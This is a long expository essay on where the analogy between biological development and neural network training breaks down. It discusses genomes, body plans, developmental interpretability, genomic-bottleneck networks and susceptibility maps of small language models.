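# Where the comparison between biological development and neural network training breaks down

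## Development, training and the comparison between them

Developmental biology is the study of how an organism gets its form as it grows from fertilised egg to adult. Neural network training is the procedure that turns a network of random numbers into a system that can recognise images or write text. Some researchers who study training describe it with terms from developmental biology, such as embryology, body plan and critical periods. The comparison is appealing because an embryo and an untrained network both start with few distinct parts and end up with specialised ones that nobody put in place by hand. Whether the borrowed terms help anyone predict anything is less clear, and depends on the details of both processes.

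### From egg to adult

An animal starts as a single cell, the fertilised egg. The egg divides repeatedly without growing between divisions, a phase called cleavage, so its material ends up in many smaller cells. These form a ball, which then folds inward at one end. Around this time the cells sort into three layers, each of which gives rise to particular cell types. Neurons, for example, come from the outer layer. Organs then form as groups of cells move, fold and act on each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015), biologists who study this sequence mostly try to explain structure, such as how a sheet of tissue folds, and tend to set aside what the folded tissue does. Researchers who look inside neural networks usually have the opposite priority and want to know what a part computes.

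The cells of one body normally all carry the same genome, or complete set of DNA. Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002), in *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, trace the differences between cells to gene expression: a muscle cell and a neuron contain the same genes but have different ones switched on. A cell's fate is the type of cell that it, or its descendants, will normally become. Differentiation is the process of becoming that type, and it usually narrows a cell's options step by step. For example, one kind of stem cell can give rise to every type of blood cell, but some of its descendants can still produce lymphocytes and no longer produce red blood cells.

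No central controller directs development. Each cell responds to its own copy of the genome and to its surroundings. Alberts and colleagues also describe cells as having a memory. A muscle cell stays a muscle cell because it retains a record of signals that reached its ancestors in the early embryo, not because the same signals keep arriving. Meanwhile, growth changes the body's proportions as well as its size.

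In the 1950s the biologist C. H. Waddington pictured a cell's development as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, with a different cell type at the bottom of each. An October 2026 article listed in Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Developmental biology* describes experimental data that are now both confirming and complicating this picture.

### From random weights to a trained network

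A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections. A random number generator sets the initial weights, so the network's outputs are useless before training.

Training improves a neural network by reducing its loss, a single number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the data. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 8.5 if the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

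Each training step then applies an update rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *L* is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Subtracting it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

A toy network has one weight, *w*, and the loss (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3. The gradient is 2(*w* − 3). If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first gradient is −6, so the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step brings the weight to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. With a learning rate of 1, the same rule would make the weight alternate between 0 and 6 forever.

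The training rule does not specify parts, circuits or a final form. Any structure in a trained network exists because it lowered the loss, arose as a by-product of changes that did, or remains from the random initialization.

In practice, computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The optimizer is the part of the program that updates the weights. Its settings include the learning rate, the batch size, the schedule that changes the learning rate during the run, and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues,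 2025), for instance, examines a small language model at four checkpoints of a 50,000-step run, and then three more models trained with different seeds.

Unlike an embryo, a neural network does not grow during training. None of its parts divide, and it has the same number of weights from the first step to the last.

Researchers often picture a training run as a single point, the current weights, following one path downhill on a loss landscape that looks a lot like Waddington's hillside. In an embryo, however, many cells with the same genome start near the top and must settle in different valleys for the body to work.

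### Who draws the comparison, and for what

Most of the people who draw the comparison work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers in this field usually analyse a network after it has been trained. In 2023 Hoogland and colleagues proposed studying its structure as it forms. They called their programme "developmental interpretability" after developmental biology, which explains an organism's final state through the key steps that lead there from the embryo. They hypothesised that enough of what a network knows, though not all of it, arises through phase transitions to organise the research around them. These are sudden changes during training after which the network works differently inside. They planned to detect them with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. They also hoped that, as in biology,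 results would carry over from one network to the next. They pointed out that although every mouse is unique, its organs fit together in the same way as those of other mice, and that a science of mice depends on this.

Safety is one reason to study how models develop during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens the analysis of finished models to an autopsy, which can establish what went wrong only after the fact. Someone who watches the training could in principle spot the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene while it is still forming. This is a good argument for studying training, but it relies on checkpoints and good measurements and does not need the comparison with biological development.

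Naomi Saphra, who has studied the training of language models for about a decade, prefers to compare it to evolution rather than development. "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," she says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about biology and evolution. In her earlier post *Interpretability Creationism*, she explains that a structure in a finished network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and that someone who analyzes only the finished network could mistake it for something important. She grants that stochastic gradient descent is not literally evolution, but the difference may matter more than she allows. The tailbone is left over from human ancestors, but a network at step 1,000 of training is an earlier stage of the same network at step 50,000. An embryo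 that keeps a structure it no longer uses would be at least as close a match.

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, collected comparisons of both kinds in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He included many caveats and told readers to treat the list with considerable caution. The note is useful because it states each mapping explicitly, so readers can compare them. Several of the mappings concern "features", the recognisable things in the input that parts of a network respond to, such as a dog's head or a change of texture.

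| In the network | In biology | What training would then be |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DNA | Evolution, since it rewrites the DNA |
| The whole network, with weights (tentatively) as its body | An organism | Development, since it builds the body |
| The whole network | A brain | Brain development, or learning |
| Features | Genes within an organism | Selection among genes |
| Features | Species in an ecosystem | Competition for niches |

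These mappings cannot all hold at once. If the weights are DNA, training changes what an organism inherits. If the weights are a body, training builds that body from an inheritance, and the DNA must be something else that stays fixed during training. Olah never claimed that the mappings were compatible, and used each for a different question. The DNA comparison, for example, comes from convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image, much as an animal with repeated segments reuses the same genes. Using several mappings is fine for generating ideas, but an argument goes wrong when it switches between them halfway, treating training as evolution to explain a vestige and as development to explain a stage.

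### Three processes in biology, one in a training run

The mappings clash because training does in one process the work that biology divides among evolution, development and learning. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of artificial networks that evolve and learn, calls these three processes phylogenetic, ontogenetic and epigenetic, following an older scheme by Sipper and colleagues. "Epigenetic" more commonly refers to chemical marks on DNA, but here it means learning.

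Evolution, development and learning are nested processes. Evolution changes genomes over many generations. Within a generation, development builds a body from one of those genomes, and the nervous system in that body learns from experience, often while development is still going on. With some exceptions, what an animal learns does not pass into the DNA of its young. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a report on neuroscience and AI, describes the genome as a compact set of rules from which the brain organises itself, in interaction with early sensory experience. An animal's visual cortex has cells that detect edges before the animal learns any particular task.

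A standard training run starts from random weights and repeatedly applies one update rule to them until training ends. If the network ends up with edge detectors, they come from the same updates as everything else in it.

Researchers disagree about which biological process neural network training resembles. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training from scratch may be closer to a simulation of evolution than to an adult learning a new concept. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) reverses the comparison by modelling evolution as the training of a network, with the variable part of the genome as the weights. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that training may compress evolution, development and learning into one process, but calls the analogy only conceptual. Compression seems the most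 accurate description, but if training stands in for all three processes, a fact about development alone gives no particular reason to expect the same of training.

Artificial systems can separate development or evolution from learning. *Structure as Computation* (2026) describes a simulation that starts from one stem cell and follows fixed rules for how cells divide, migrate and differentiate, drawn from data on gene activity in the mouse cortex. It produces 5,000 cells, of which only 85 become mature neurons. Gradient-based training begins after that, and the network recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy after one pass through the data. Much simpler models reach about the same accuracy, so the simulation is interesting mainly because it separates development from training. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) separates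 evolution from learning. Networks with a simulated evolutionary past performed no better at first than networks without one, but learned about ten times faster. So a network shaped by more than one process can learn very differently from one that is only trained.

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, have a good reply to the objection that training lacks evolution. They place evolution in the research field, where the papers at each year's machine learning conferences form a population. Algorithms vary, later papers take over traits from earlier ones, and some traits spread while others die out. They define development as everything that turns the written description of an algorithm into a trained model, including the programming. On this view, training is part of development, so it doesn't need to include evolution,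 just as the growth of an embryo doesn't.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed an enormous amount of text for its training, but Olah's note points out that it can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its input. Its weights don't change when it does this. If this counts as lifetime learning, there are three nested processes, in which the field evolves, each training run develops a network, and the trained network learns from what it reads.

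This mapping is coherent and probably the best one available, but it has two problems. Kaznatcheev and Kording concede the first, which is that nobody knows what plays the part of the gene in a research field. The second is that the middle process, training, still covers both development and learning. An animal gets its body and first wiring from development, and learns about its particular world largely afterwards. Training forms a language model's circuits and supplies its knowledge of French geography in the same steps, from the same data. The appeal to the research field doesn't separate the two processes within a single run.

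### Likenesses, differences and open points

Every analogy involves differences, so pointing some out does not refute it. The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates with the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of shared properties, such as having mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as that billiard balls have colours and molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to be shared or different, and these are the ones that suggest experiments. One example is whether molecules have the same cross section as billiard balls when they scatter off each other.

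The positive analogy between embryos and networks includes the change from few distinct parts to many, through intermediate states that a researcher can observe. Cell division and growth belong to the negative analogy. The questions that make the comparison worthwhile all began in the neutral analogy: whether the same arrangement of parts appears regardless of the seed, whether a deficit early in training does lasting harm, and whether broad distinctions form before fine ones.

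Hesse also set conditions for trusting an argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lists three. The two systems must share observable properties. The known similarities must be causally connected to the further property being inferred. And the systems must have no known essential differences. The comparison of training with development does not meet the third condition if the absence of cell division in training counts as an essential difference. A defender can answer that what is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn, and that cell division has little bearing on whether early damage lasts. This seems right, so each developmental term must be assessed separately.

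Counting the similarities between development and training will not settle whether the comparison holds. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Philosophers disagree about how much support an analogy can give a hypothesis. In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, Hesse contrasts the view that a model is "a mere crutch to aid the imagination" with the stronger claim that it can provide rational predictions in a new domain, and works out what kind of logic the stronger claim would need. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher of analogy, holds that the similarities are already common knowledge, so observing them cannot make a hypothesis more probable. They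 can only show that it deserves to be taken seriously. The dispute makes little practical difference for neural networks, because small networks are easy to experiment on and anyone who draws a prediction from embryology can test it.

### Telling a prediction from a new name

Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning shows how to use an analogy well. In 1749 he listed a dozen properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. He knew that sharp points attract electricity, but nobody knew whether they attract lightning, so he asked for an experiment. He wrote down what his analogy predicted before anyone had observed it, and the experiment could have proved him wrong.

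The opposite case is relabelling, which gives a known phenomenon a new name and implies no new observation. Four questions tell the two apart:

1. Does the term imply an observation that existing theory did not?
2. Did someone state that implication before making the measurement?
3. Could the measurement have come out against it?
4. Does an existing technical term already mean the same thing?

A term that yields real predictions gets a yes to each of the first three questions and a no to the fourth.

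The comparison can be useful without being right. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light of the elements for the frequency patterns of a vibrating string or fork. Quantum theory eventually explained that light differently. The acoustic analogy was wrong, but it gave the physicists a pattern to look for, and they could notice when it was not there.

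Differentiation is a test case for the comparison. A researcher who sees the parts of a network become distinct and calls this differentiation has only named the observation. The term adds a prediction if it includes the biological idea of stepwise narrowing, since broad distinctions should then appear before fine ones. Even then, a mathematical theory of learning might already predict that order, in which case embryology would add nothing.

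It matters whether researchers state what the analogy predicts before or after they see the results, because a flexible analogy can be made to fit almost any result. A structure that forms early and stays can be called part of the body plan, one that forms early and stops mattering can be called a vestige, and one that disappears can be explained as metamorphosis. The historian Nancy Stepan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warned that an entrenched analogy can lead researchers to construct data that conform to it.

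*Model Medicine* (2026) proposes fifteen medical-style subdisciplines for the study of AI models. One of them, "Model Developmental Biology", covers training dynamics, curriculum effects and the emergence of capabilities at scale. Machine learning researchers already study all three under those names.

A relabelling may still do some good by changing what people look at. Olah likes biological comparisons because they draw attention to the details inside a network, whereas comparisons with physics encourage people to take a broader view. But a researcher can get much the same benefit by following the advice in *Interpretability Creationism* to run every analysis on several checkpoints, not only the last.

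## Does anything in training correspond to a genome?

An animal's genome is a molecule, so it is easy to find. Looking for a counterpart in neural network training is easier if we define a genome by what it does. Parents pass it to their offspring, and it is compact compared with the body that develops from it. Nearly every cell carries a copy and keeps reading from it throughout development. It also varies between individuals, so selection can change it over generations.

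The genome matters to the comparison because it makes development repeatable. Cats have kittens and dogs have puppies, but Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that parents do not pass their form directly to their offspring. Each new animal has to rebuild it from what the egg contains.

### Why a genome cannot list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence holds about 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 0.8 gigabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the space needed to write out the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes

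$$\log_2 10^{11} \approx 36.5 \text{ bits}$$

and naming the target of every synapse therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high on these figures, but recording the strength of each synapse as well would widen it.

Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table marking each possible connection as present or absent needs only about 91,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. The wiring is also nearly the same from one worm to the next.

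A mammal's genome must contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. For example, the short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Real neurons also recognise each other by proteins on their surfaces. According to *Inverse expression of Ten3 and Lphn2 across the developing mouse brain* (2026), fewer than 3,000 human genes code for such proteins, so neurons have to use them in combinations and at different concentrations. Zador calls the need to specify a brain with so little DNA the "genomic bottleneck".

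One objection to this arithmetic is that it overstates how complex the brain is. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's result that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produced it, so if a gigabyte of DNA is enough to build a brain, most of the wiring must be redundant. *Constructive connectomics* makes a similar point about the mouse, whose connections would fill about 10 terabytes as a plain list. Both are right, but Zador's conclusion still holds, because the arithmetic is meant to show that the genome contains no such list, and it shows this however redundant the list would be.

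Chaitin's limit also shows how a neural network differs from an organism. A program computes the final weights from the training code, the seed and the data. A script that trains a small network to read handwritten digits might be a few thousand characters long, not counting the general-purpose software it runs on. The seed is a single number, and a short program can regenerate all the random starting weights from it, so they add little information. The standard collection of 60,000 training digits holds about 376 million bits before compression. Anything substantial in the final weights must therefore have come from the data, whereas a spider can build a web soon after birth, when it has had little experience to learn from.

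### Candidates for the role

Three things in a training run could play the part of the genome.

| What a genome does | Architecture and training code | Random starting weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes from parent to offspring | Yes, researchers reuse and adapt it | No, each run draws new ones | Only if a new model starts from an old one |
| Is compact compared with the result | Yes | No, although the seed is | No, they are the result |
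| Has a copy in nearly every cell | No | No | No |
| Stays in use throughout development | Partly, since the update rule runs at every step | No, training overwrites them | No, they exist only at the end |
| Varies and undergoes selection | Yes, across the research field | Hardly ever | Sometimes, when engineers build on the best models |

A model's architecture and training code come closest to a genome. Kaznatcheev and Kording count everything downstream of this written specification as development, and they compare weights to blood vessels. Vessels grow towards cells that signal a need for oxygen, so they fit the body forming around them without the genome giving each vessel's position. Similarly, training adjusts weights to fit each other and the data without anyone specifying them individually. Researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand, as part of the specification.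 Automatic search can now choose them during the run, which Kaznatcheev and Kording describe as a move from genetic to developmental control. They point out that genomes can shrink in the same way, when development comes to rely on a cue from the environment instead of an encoded one.

On this view, a neural network is like an organism shaped almost entirely by its environment. The view is coherent, but I would use the word "genome" for whatever the environment doesn't shape only with heavy qualification.

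The same code and architecture will produce a network that recognises digits or one that recognises clothing, depending only on the training images, but no environment turns a cat embryo into a dog. Unlike a genome, which carries information about a particular kind of organism, training code carries very little about the particular network it produces. It does carry some, such as the assumption in convolutional architectures that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. Zador treats this assumption as the sort of innate constraint that evolution would produce in an animal.

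The training code also can't make the parts of a network different from each other in the way a genome does for cells. Each cell in an embryo has its own copy of the genome and reads only some of it, whereas the parts of a network have no copies of the code, and one external program updates them all.

The **random starting weights** are a weaker candidate. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much they matter by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They varied only the scale of the starting weights, using 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5. They then measured the gap in accuracy on new images between the best and worst scales, averaged over ten seeds.

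With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from about 85% at the smallest scale to about 59% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 percentage points. All of these networks classified at least 99.5% of the training images correctly, so training accuracy didn't reveal the difference. Extending the runs from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the gap almost unchanged. Switching the optimizer to Adam, AdamW or Muon cut it to between 4 and 5 points. With a standard, well-tuned recipe that includes a higher learning rate and weight decay, the gap was 0.0 and accuracy reached 94.2%.

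A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why longer training need not help. Suppose that it outputs *abx* for an input *x*, and that the loss is (*abx* − *y*)², where *y* is the correct answer. If the training steps are extremely small, then

$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(b^2)}{dt} = -4abx\,(abx - y)$$

and the difference *a*² − *b*² keeps its starting value forever. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks that difference by a factor of *e*^(−2λ*t*), where *t* is training time. What erases the starting point is the total amount of decay, which depends on λ and the learning rate as well as on the number of steps. The full-sized networks behaved similarly. In one setting, five times as much weight decay reduced the gap from 17.4 points to less than 1.

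Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights, not their pattern, and tested one family of networks on one set of small images. Networks with equal accuracy may also differ internally. Even so, the result counts against treating the starting weights as a genome, because good training made their scale irrelevant to accuracy, whereas DNA still matters in a well-fed animal.

Trained weights resemble a genome only when an engineer uses them as the starting point for another model. The new model then inherits from the old one, and popular models have many descendants. But Zador notes that this usually passes on all or much of the connection matrix, whereas animals pass on only what fits in the genome. Reusing weights is therefore more like copying an adult brain, with its memories, than inheriting a genome.

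### The argument from the missing genome

Critics of the comparison can build an argument on this:

1. In an embryo, a compact, inherited genome does much to settle what kind of organism develops.
2. In a standard training run, nothing inherited does this to a similar degree. The code is general, the starting weights are random, and the data supply the rest.
3. Many terms from embryology owe their predictive power to the genome. Biologists expect mouse embryos to form the same organs in the same places because mice share nearly all their DNA.
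4. Such terms therefore do not bring their predictions with them when researchers apply them to training.

Several biologists accept the contrast between inherited information and random initial weights. Mitchell and Cheney write that each new machine learning model starts with random weights and must learn its own compressed representation, while an animal inherits one that evolution has already made. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger says in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022) that deep learning has no genome and no growth process that produces a network before learning begins.

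The main objection is that the argument relies on an outdated picture of the genome as a program for building the organism. In *Biophysics and systems biology*, the physiologist Denis Noble (2010) argues that DNA consists of templates for proteins and switches that control their use, and that the switches need input from the rest of the organism and its environment. No computer could run the sequence and produce an animal. The instructions for one protein often lie in scattered pieces that cells can join in several ways, and something other than the sequence determines how they are joined. Gene activity is also partly random and varies continuously, unlike the steps of a digital program. Noble concludes that DNA is more like a database that the organism draws on.

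Bard (2013), in *Systems Biology*, reaches the same conclusion and gives an example from the heart. Blood leaves the early heart through a single tube, which later divides in two. Two streams of blood spiral through the tube side by side, and their forces distort its inner wall and start the partition. The genome helps to set up the tube and the muscle that drives the blood, but it does not need an instruction for where to divide the tube.

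These are good reasons to stop calling the genome a program, but they barely weaken the argument. A database can also be inherited, compact, and different in cats and dogs, which is all the first premise requires. A more radical view, developmental systems theory, treats the genome as one inherited resource among many, with no special status. A proponent could count training data as another such resource and say that networks and embryos differ only in their mix of resources. But the mix still matters, because if most of what distinguishes one trained network from another comes from data, predictions based on shared DNA need some other support.

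Mitchell and Cheney replace the picture of the genome as a program with one from machine learning. They compare the genome to the compressed layer of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and to expand such numbers into new images. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the compression and development to the expansion. No single number in the compressed layer need correspond to a nose or an ear, just as few genes correspond to a single body part. If the network is trained on images of horses, each new sample of numbers produces a different horse.

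The analogy explains why many genes affect each trait and why development tolerates small errors. But it fits poorly with comparing training to development, because it matches training to evolution and development to running the finished decoder. Mitchell and Cheney also note that an embryo, unlike a trained model, has to build its own decoder as it develops, because each new type of cell reads the DNA differently.

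Defenders of the comparison can find better support in Hiesinger's *The Self-Assembling Brain*, which argues that the information in a neural network, biological or artificial, has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. A genome can be short because it describes how to grow a brain, and nobody can work out the finished brain from it without letting the growth happen. Similarly, engineers generally cannot work out the final weights from the code, seed and data without running the training or doing something equally laborious. This likeness holds even if nothing in training corresponds to a genome. But growth produces a great deal of structure from a small input by applying rules repeatedly, while training also takes in a huge amount of new information as it runs.

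The third premise is the most open to challenge. Mice resemble each other because they share DNA, but networks could resemble each other for a different reason, such as having the same architecture and data. The absence of a genome therefore removes one reason to expect a common form, but does not show that networks lack one.

### Networks that do have a genome

Some researchers have given artificial networks a genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. They gave every neuron in the large network a binary label, a little like the set of marker proteins on a real neuron. The small network takes two neurons' labels and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

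To find a good genome, the team trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy of those weights became the large network's next starting point. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
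|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random weights gets about 10% on either task. When the team shuffled the weights generated for the digits, accuracy also dropped to 10%, so the small network had encoded the weights' arrangement, not just their typical sizes.

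The genome gave the CIFAR-10 networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. Their learning curves matched those of ordinary networks that had already reached the same accuracy. In the experiment with a simulated evolutionary past, the networks learned faster but had no head start. Inherited information can evidently help in more than one way, and knowing that a network has a genome is not enough to predict which.

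The genome did not always capture something general. A genome for digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing images. A genome for CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, though it was 92 times smaller. Most of the general knowledge seemed to be in the early layers, since transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

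Compression also changed what some networks learned. In a simulation that rewards a cheetah-like figure for moving forward, ordinary networks often made the figure tumble on its head or slide on its back. Networks from a genome with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the team increased gravity by half.

Like a genome, the small network is compact and passes from one round to the next with changes. Otherwise it resembles a genome only loosely. A program reads it once per round to fill in all the large network's weights, with no cells and no growth. Both networks learn by gradient descent, and what the large network learns feeds directly back into the small one. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, and that biological evolution does not work this way.

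*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), a successor, applies the idea to networks built from repeated modules. In these tasks, the network must remember a string of binary digits, and it gains a module each time the string gets longer. Every module has the same internal weights, and a small network generates only the weights between modules. The number of trainable parameters stays almost constant as the task gets harder, while direct training needs more parameters for every added module. With smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better.

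The most informative result for ordinary training is that the generated wiring was far more regular than directly trained wiring. Connections into one generated module closely resembled those into the next, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90. When Hamidi and colleagues trained the same connections directly, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.14. A shared set of rules leaves a repetitive pattern in the wiring, which direct training did not produce by itself. Ordinary networks can be compressed in other ways, and engineers can often delete 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, but this doesn't provide a rule for generating the connections that remain.

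Other systems include growth. In *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), the wiring depends on which genes each neuron expresses and how those genes interact, although the model starts after the neurons have formed. Neural developmental programs and related methods that use cellular automata go further and grow a network through local rules. *MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025) starts from one cell on a grid. Its genome sets how fast cells release morphogens, how these signalling substances spread and inhibit each other, and what concentrations make a cell divide, become a neuron or extend a connection, but it doesn't specify individual neurons.

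Glybovets and Medvid used simulated evolution to search for genomes that would grow networks with a chosen number of neurons, connections and starting points. They ran the search 20 times for each of 20 targets and met every target at least once, although the success rate for the hardest was only 25%. They then searched for genomes that would grow networks able to balance a pole on a moving cart. In 94 of 100 runs, the initial population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect solution, so this test provides little evidence about what evolution can find.

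Most random genomes do badly, however. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) grew 50,000 networks from random 54-parameter genomes, and 95.3% of them were poor at balancing the pole. The same genome always grew the same network, whereas even genetically identical animals differ. The researchers then let each connection change during use according to how active the neurons at its two ends were. This rescued hardly any of the poor networks but improved many that were already fairly competent, so the benefit of learning depended on how well growth had gone.

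All these systems needed an extra component that standard training does not have. This component either gave the networks abilities before they learned anything or made their wiring follow a rule. Ordinary training works well without such a component. If networks trained from different seeds still turn out alike, the similarity must come from the architecture, data and weight-update rule they share.

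## Do trained networks share a body plan?

A body plan is the set of features that members of a large animal group share, such as their symmetry, tissue layers and division into segments. Flies, fish and people all have a front and a rear, a back and a belly, and matching left and right sides. Adults can depart from the plan. A starfish larva has left and right sides, but the adult has arms arranged around a centre. Biologists therefore look for the plan in embryos, which are most alike across related species partway through development.

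Shared genes help lay out the body plan. Hox genes are active in different regions from head to tail, and they determine what each region becomes. In a fruit fly, they determine which segments grow legs, wings or antennae. The segments themselves form by other means. Flies and vertebrates inherited Hox genes from a distant common ancestor.

To share a body plan in this sense, trained networks would need the same parts in the same arrangement. That arrangement would also have to appear early and have a shared cause, such as a common architecture or common data.

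### A serpent made of text

Wang and colleagues argue that language models do have a body plan. They compared four small models that differ only in their random seeds. Each is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which parts called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each has about 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads. Researchers number the heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

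To find out what the heads do, the team measured their susceptibilities. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed this idea from physics, where the response of a material to a weak magnetic field reveals something about its structure. For a language model, the weak disturbance is to make one token slightly more common in a particular context. The susceptibility of a head *C* to a token *y* in a context *x* is

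$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on that one token, *L* is the average loss, and φ is the rise in *L* when only the weights of head *C* change from their trained values. The covariance is over many sets of weights close to the trained ones, sampled by taking noisy training steps that favour low loss.

Suppose in three such samples the changes to a head raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2 units, while ℓ − *L* for some token is 0, 2 and 4. The covariance is 10/3 − 1 × 2, or about 1.33, so the susceptibility is −1.33. Predictions of this token tend to get worse as damage to the head increases, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the token's values were 4, 2 and 0 instead, the susceptibility would be +1.33, and they would say the head suppresses the token.

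Each token in its context gets 16 of these numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues computed them for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, patents and emails. They then made a three-dimensional map of the tokens with UMAP, a program that arranges points in a few dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and published flat views of the map. Biologists also use UMAP to display gene activity in thousands of cells. In the analogy, a token with its context is a cell, and its 16 susceptibilities are the cell's pattern of gene activity.

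The map of the first model is long and thin. The team coloured its points by token type and named the shape the "rainbow serpent". The serpent's length follows the first principal component, the direction in which the points spread out most. This component accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. Tokens that most attention heads suppress lie towards the serpent's head, and tokens that most heads express lie towards its tail. The second component runs from belly to back and accounted for 2.62% of the variance at the end of training.

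At step 900 the colours were mixed. By step 17,500 they formed stripes, with word endings along the back and induction patterns on the belly. An induction pattern is a repeated sequence, such as a second "Marie Curie" later in a text. The induction circuit predicts the repeat in two steps. A previous-token head in the first layer marks the first "Curie" as following "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the marked token and makes "Curie" more likely to come next.

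The serpent also grew thicker as this circuit formed. Among induction tokens alone, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. All four seeds ended with similar overall shapes and stripes. Wang and colleagues call this a "universal body plan" and suggest that it results partly from the architecture and the data.

### What the axes measure

Each point in the serpent is a token in its context, and the researchers chose how many tokens to include. All 16 heads exist from step 0, so no part of the network grows when the serpent thickens. The researchers compare the heads to genes because each head supplies one number to the activity pattern.

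The map still contains information about the network. The team measured the same tokens at each checkpoint, so the colours must have become sorted because the weights changed. This is good evidence that the heads came to respond differently to different types of token, but networks can have specialised parts without sharing a layout.

The axes are a weaker basis for a body plan. Almost any cloud of points has a first principal component, and its sign is arbitrary, so either end of the serpent could be called the head. By contrast, an embryo's axis is a physical line, and cells develop differently depending on where they are along it.

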